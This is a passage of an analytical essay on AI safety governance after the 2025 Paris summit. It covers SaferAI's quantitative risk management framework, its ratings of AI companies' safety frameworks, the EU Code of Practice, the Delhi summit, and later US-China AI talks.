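The dates cannot show who kept existential risk out of the text before 30 January. Donald Trump had been president for only ten days by then, and diplomats usually work on such texts for weeks, as Worldcrunch points out. There may have been an early American objection or a later warning, or the French may have guessed what Washington wanted and avoided an argument. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said on 10 February that his country was still negotiating, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to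 sign AI summit agreement*. But nobody has reported that Britain or anyone else proposed a passage on loss of control and that the US vetoed it.

France's motives are easier to establish. It had renamed the summit eight months before Trump took office, and it wanted investment. The French government and Mistral had also lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act, so France had little reason to highlight companies' safety promises.

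American pressure might therefore explain part of the declaration's flaws, but Campos and Touzet complained mainly about the programme and how the organisers talked about risk. No report suggests that Washington decided which room the scientists got or whether companies presented their frameworks, and France could have changed both without needing anyone's signature.

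## What did SaferAI propose instead, and what came of it?

SaferAI thought most companies' risk management frameworks were badly designed, so time on the main stage in Paris would only have been a start. It published its own framework the same month as the summit. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticized AI companies for mostly ignoring the literature on risk management, and explained how the companies could borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power.

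### From a danger to a number

A company starts by identifying what could go wrong. It goes through published lists of risks and leaves one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. It then has staff and outsiders attack the model without a fixed list of dangers, because a new ability can create an unforeseen risk. For example, a model that can read very long documents might help a user make a biological weapon using papers they paste in, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. For each serious risk, the company writes a scenario tracing each step from the model's abilities to real harm.

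Next, the company sets a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept. Ideally this combines a probability with an amount of damage over a year. Campos and colleagues think regulators should choose this limit through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No regulator had done this for AI, so Campos and colleagues wanted companies to consult the public and state their own tolerances in the meantime.

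No test can directly measure the yearly probability of a disaster, so the company measures two substitutes. The key risk indicator represents the danger and is usually the model's score on an ability test. The strength of the safeguards is represented by a key control indicator, such as how often people trick the model into breaking its rules. The company sets thresholds for these in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain level.

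The paper's example, which is explicitly fictional, involves Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models. If a model solves 60% of them, the company must have "security level 3". Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk he gave that August, explained that this means nobody short of a state can steal the model, even with an employee's help. The aim is to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper has "below $500M", almost certainly a slip.)

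The paper doesn't include the calculation behind this, but made-up numbers show how it could work. Suppose experts think criminals have a 10% chance each year of stealing the model from a company with ordinary security, and a 30% chance of causing $500 million in damage if they get it. Multiplying the two gives 3% a year, three times the limit. If level 3 security cuts the chance of theft to 2%, the risk falls to 0.6%, and the company can go ahead. If it can't reach level 3, it has to pause development until it can. A real estimate would also need to include other ways the model could cause harm, such as misuse by paying customers.

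A company with a more capable model therefore needs better safeguards, or must admit it is accepting more risk. Campos and colleagues think few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so companies would mostly have to limit capabilities. They want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less pressure to meet a release date. They also want a named manager responsible for each risk, a chief risk officer who can challenge decisions but doesn't make them, and independent auditors.

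*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a SaferAI post about an earlier version of the framework, explains why SaferAI cares so much about the tolerance. It includes a typical argument over whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A critic thinks a disaster that could kill over a million people is quite likely, while a defender puts the chance at about 5%. When the critic asks whether that is acceptable, the defender says yes, because nobody could get it much lower and not building the technology is at least as risky. More tests of the model won't settle the argument, because the critic and the defender disagree about how much risk people should have to accept.

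A company that sets a capability threshold has already decided what counts as too dangerous, but without telling anyone what it decided. If governments never agree on this, each company decides for everyone else. This is probably why SaferAI had reason to regret that governments at the Paris summit said nothing about thresholds, although Campos and Touzet did not mention this reason.

The proposal's weak point is its probability estimates. Many would come from surveys of experts, because there is no record of AI catastrophes like the record of crashes that aviation regulators use. Campos and colleagues admit that linking capabilities to real-world risk remains difficult. SaferAI replies that nuclear engineers' early estimates were also poor, and improved once they published their methods and outsiders criticised them. This is a fair point, although engineers can test a valve thousands of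 times and can't test a criminal gang's behaviour that way. A commenter on the post also argued that careful management at the leading companies won't help much if openly available models catch up with theirs a few years later.

### How the companies scored

SaferAI turned its framework into the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to grade twelve companies. In a 2026 version of their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they weight the criteria and divide them into four equally important areas. A company gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its commitment is nearly as good as possible.

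Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median score was 18%.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
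| Limiting risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues concede that their standard is "aspirational", but they use the last column to argue that the low scores don't just mean it is impossible to meet. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy what banks and airlines already do.

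The companies did especially badly on defining a risk tolerance, the subject SaferAI cares about most. None reached 25%, and they tended to use words like "severe" without defining them. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unknown risks.

These scores rate companies' written commitments, so a careless company can do well by writing a good document, while a careful one that publishes little gets a low score. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Google DeepMind complained that SaferAI had not taken all of the company's safety work into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI did leave some of that work out, because it wanted to judge only lasting commitments.

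It is harder to tell whether companies have improved since SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic then led six companies with 2.2 out of 5, while xAI got zero. By July 2025, Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had previously scored twice as high. SaferAI had changed the test between the two rounds, although Semafor described them as "the same analysis". The 2024 ratings used everything the companies had published and did not grade governance, while the 2025 ratings used only the frameworks and based a quarter of the score on governance. Anthropic's drop from 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, to 34% therefore doesn't show that it got worse. xAI's rise to 16% is easier to explain, since in 2024 it had published almost nothing to grade.

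Some promises clearly became weaker. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped this commitment. Anthropic, which had the highest score, removed its promise to pause unilaterally from its framework in February 2026, too late to affect that score. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length, but it weakened the company's version of the promise to stop, which was the strongest part of the Seoul commitments.

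G42's third place calls for some caution, because SaferAI helped write its framework. Campos said in his August talk that "we co-wrote" it. Stelling and colleagues put it more mildly in two footnotes, saying that SaferAI "contributed to the process". They had several researchers check every company's scores and published the reasons for each one, so readers can examine how G42 was scored. But their description of the scoring process includes no special arrangement for G42, such as an outside scorer. Even fair scoring would have given G42 an advantage, because the people who set the criteria had helped write its framework.

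### The EU Code of Practice

The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and the EU was SaferAI's best hope of making them do better. Campos and Touzet had praised early drafts of the EU's Code of Practice in their RUSI commentary, and the final version uses a method very close to SaferAI's.

In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Papadatos explains that companies that sign the Code of Practice must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, estimate how likely and how bad each harm would be, and add safeguards until the risk is low enough. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in independent evaluators and report serious incidents within two to 15 days. In return, regulators will presume that companies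 that follow the Code comply with the AI Act.

Campos called the Code "a major success" in his talk and said it had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's own framework. He was especially pleased that companies would have to describe the scenarios they were worried about, because it is hard to criticise a threshold without knowing what it is for. He called the Code's security goal "a very big deal" because he read it as essentially security level 3, which includes protection against theft by insiders. He said Anthropic had removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4.

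Papadatos was also enthusiastic, but he listed many gaps in the Code. It does not cover models that companies use only internally, which is a serious omission for loss-of-control risks. Fines of up to 3% of global turnover might not deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Most importantly for SaferAI, companies still choose their own level of acceptable risk. The Code therefore includes most of the procedure SaferAI proposed, but not the publicly agreed risk tolerance on which it was supposed to be based.

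Both men had reasons to like the Code. Papadatos had commented on the drafts, and Campos's organisation advises companies on this kind of work. But Campos also made a testable prediction. His "rough guess" was that companies would have to be meeting about three quarters of the commitments by mid-2026, and he expected visible effects by then.

The results a year later were mixed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranked Mistral last. xAI, which Campos had listed among the signatories, had fallen from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, which had not signed when he spoke, had risen from sixth to fourth. The index covers much more than the Code, so it can't show whether companies are complying, but the Code had evidently not raised standards everywhere.

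The idea of giving frameworks legal force has spread beyond Europe. Stelling and colleagues explain that California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### Two kinds of summit

For the summits themselves, Campos and Touzet borrowed an Oxford report's idea of splitting future summits into two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and the other, with many more participants, on using AI for the public good. The report was probably a paper co-written by Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who argued for the same plan in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. She asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has hardly any AI industry. Most developing countries, meanwhile, care more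 about access to the technology than about catastrophes.

India did not adopt this plan for the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers set up seven working groups under a single broad agenda, one of them on safety. Brazil and Japan chaired the safety group, which was supposed to produce a shared collection of testing tools and a "global governance framework for AI". The organisers gave few details about the framework.

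People disagreed about whether this put safety back on the agenda. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". Transformer thought this would make Delhi slightly better than Paris, though nobody it spoke to expected anything as concrete as the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect worried that so many topics would dilute what Bletchley had started. Others saw a chance to involve developing countries. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a nonprofit, said the safety field had done this poorly, and researchers planned to use the summit to launch an AI safety network for those countries.

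Singh also argued that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that after two years "the worst has not come true". Two years without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, the limit in SaferAI's example, two years would pass without one about 98% of the time.

The Delhi summit therefore included safety in its programme, which is more than Paris did with company frameworks, but it did not create the separate track that SaferAI wanted. Stuart Russell's attack on governments at the summit suggests that the people most worried about catastrophe were not satisfied.

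### Geneva, 1955

If the two-track plan failed, Campos and Touzet wanted a new forum. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared technical knowledge. They credited it with drawing attention to nuclear safety and leading to a permanent forum for nuclear governance, presumably the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

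This gives the conference too much credit. President Eisenhower had proposed the agency in 1953, and governments were already negotiating over it when the scientists met. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for years afterwards. Sharing civilian technology could also help a country build nuclear explosives. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

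AI would be harder to govern than nuclear technology in some ways. Governments controlled nuclear technology in 1955, and inspectors could later count fuel rods. Private companies own most frontier models, and anyone who steals one can copy it.

Much like the Paris summit, the Geneva conference was mainly about the benefits of a dangerous technology. Scientists were at the centre in Geneva but mostly at side events in Paris. The analogy offers a fairly modest lesson, which is that rivals who distrust each other can start with technical questions on which neither has much to lose.

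Campos and Touzet also hoped that Britain and the EU would form an "AI risk management bloc" and present themselves as champions of safe AI. No formal bloc seems to have formed. The idea relied on Britain wanting to defend the Bletchley legacy, and its refusal to sign the Paris declaration was only weak evidence that it did. However, people with British experience did help write the EU's Code. Its nine chairs and vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded Britain's AI institute, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their work on the Code is a form of cooperation, but it does not commit the British government to anything.

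### Leaving the summits altogether

Ó hÉigeartaigh shared most of SaferAI's complaints about Paris but drew a different conclusion. In his own commentary for RUSI, he wrote that trying to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals "would be a mistake". He thought that combining extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would confuse all three subjects, set their supporters against each other and produce watered-down agreements. He argued that safety needed separate channels, with technical and security experts closely involved.

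He also favored a narrow process on the most advanced models because any serious agreement needs the United States, and he thought the Trump administration would accept such a process more easily than broad regulation. He suggested starting with dangers that every major power fears, such as criminals using AI to attack infrastructure, and hoped a country like Singapore could help bring China and the West together.

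A two-track summit would meet some of these objections, because the frontier group could be small and technical. But it would still depend on the host, who could easily change the agenda, as happened in Paris. On the other hand, leaders already attend the summits. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that after a future disaster, governments would be grateful to have a regular meeting in place.

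Events in 2026 moved in Ó hÉigeartaigh's direction. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two countries had announced direct talks on AI in September, along with a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

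These talks between the United States and China are probably the closest thing so far to the dialogue between rivals that Campos and Touzet admired in the Geneva conference. But Campos and Touzet had imagined Britain and the EU leading the way, and neither is part of the talks.
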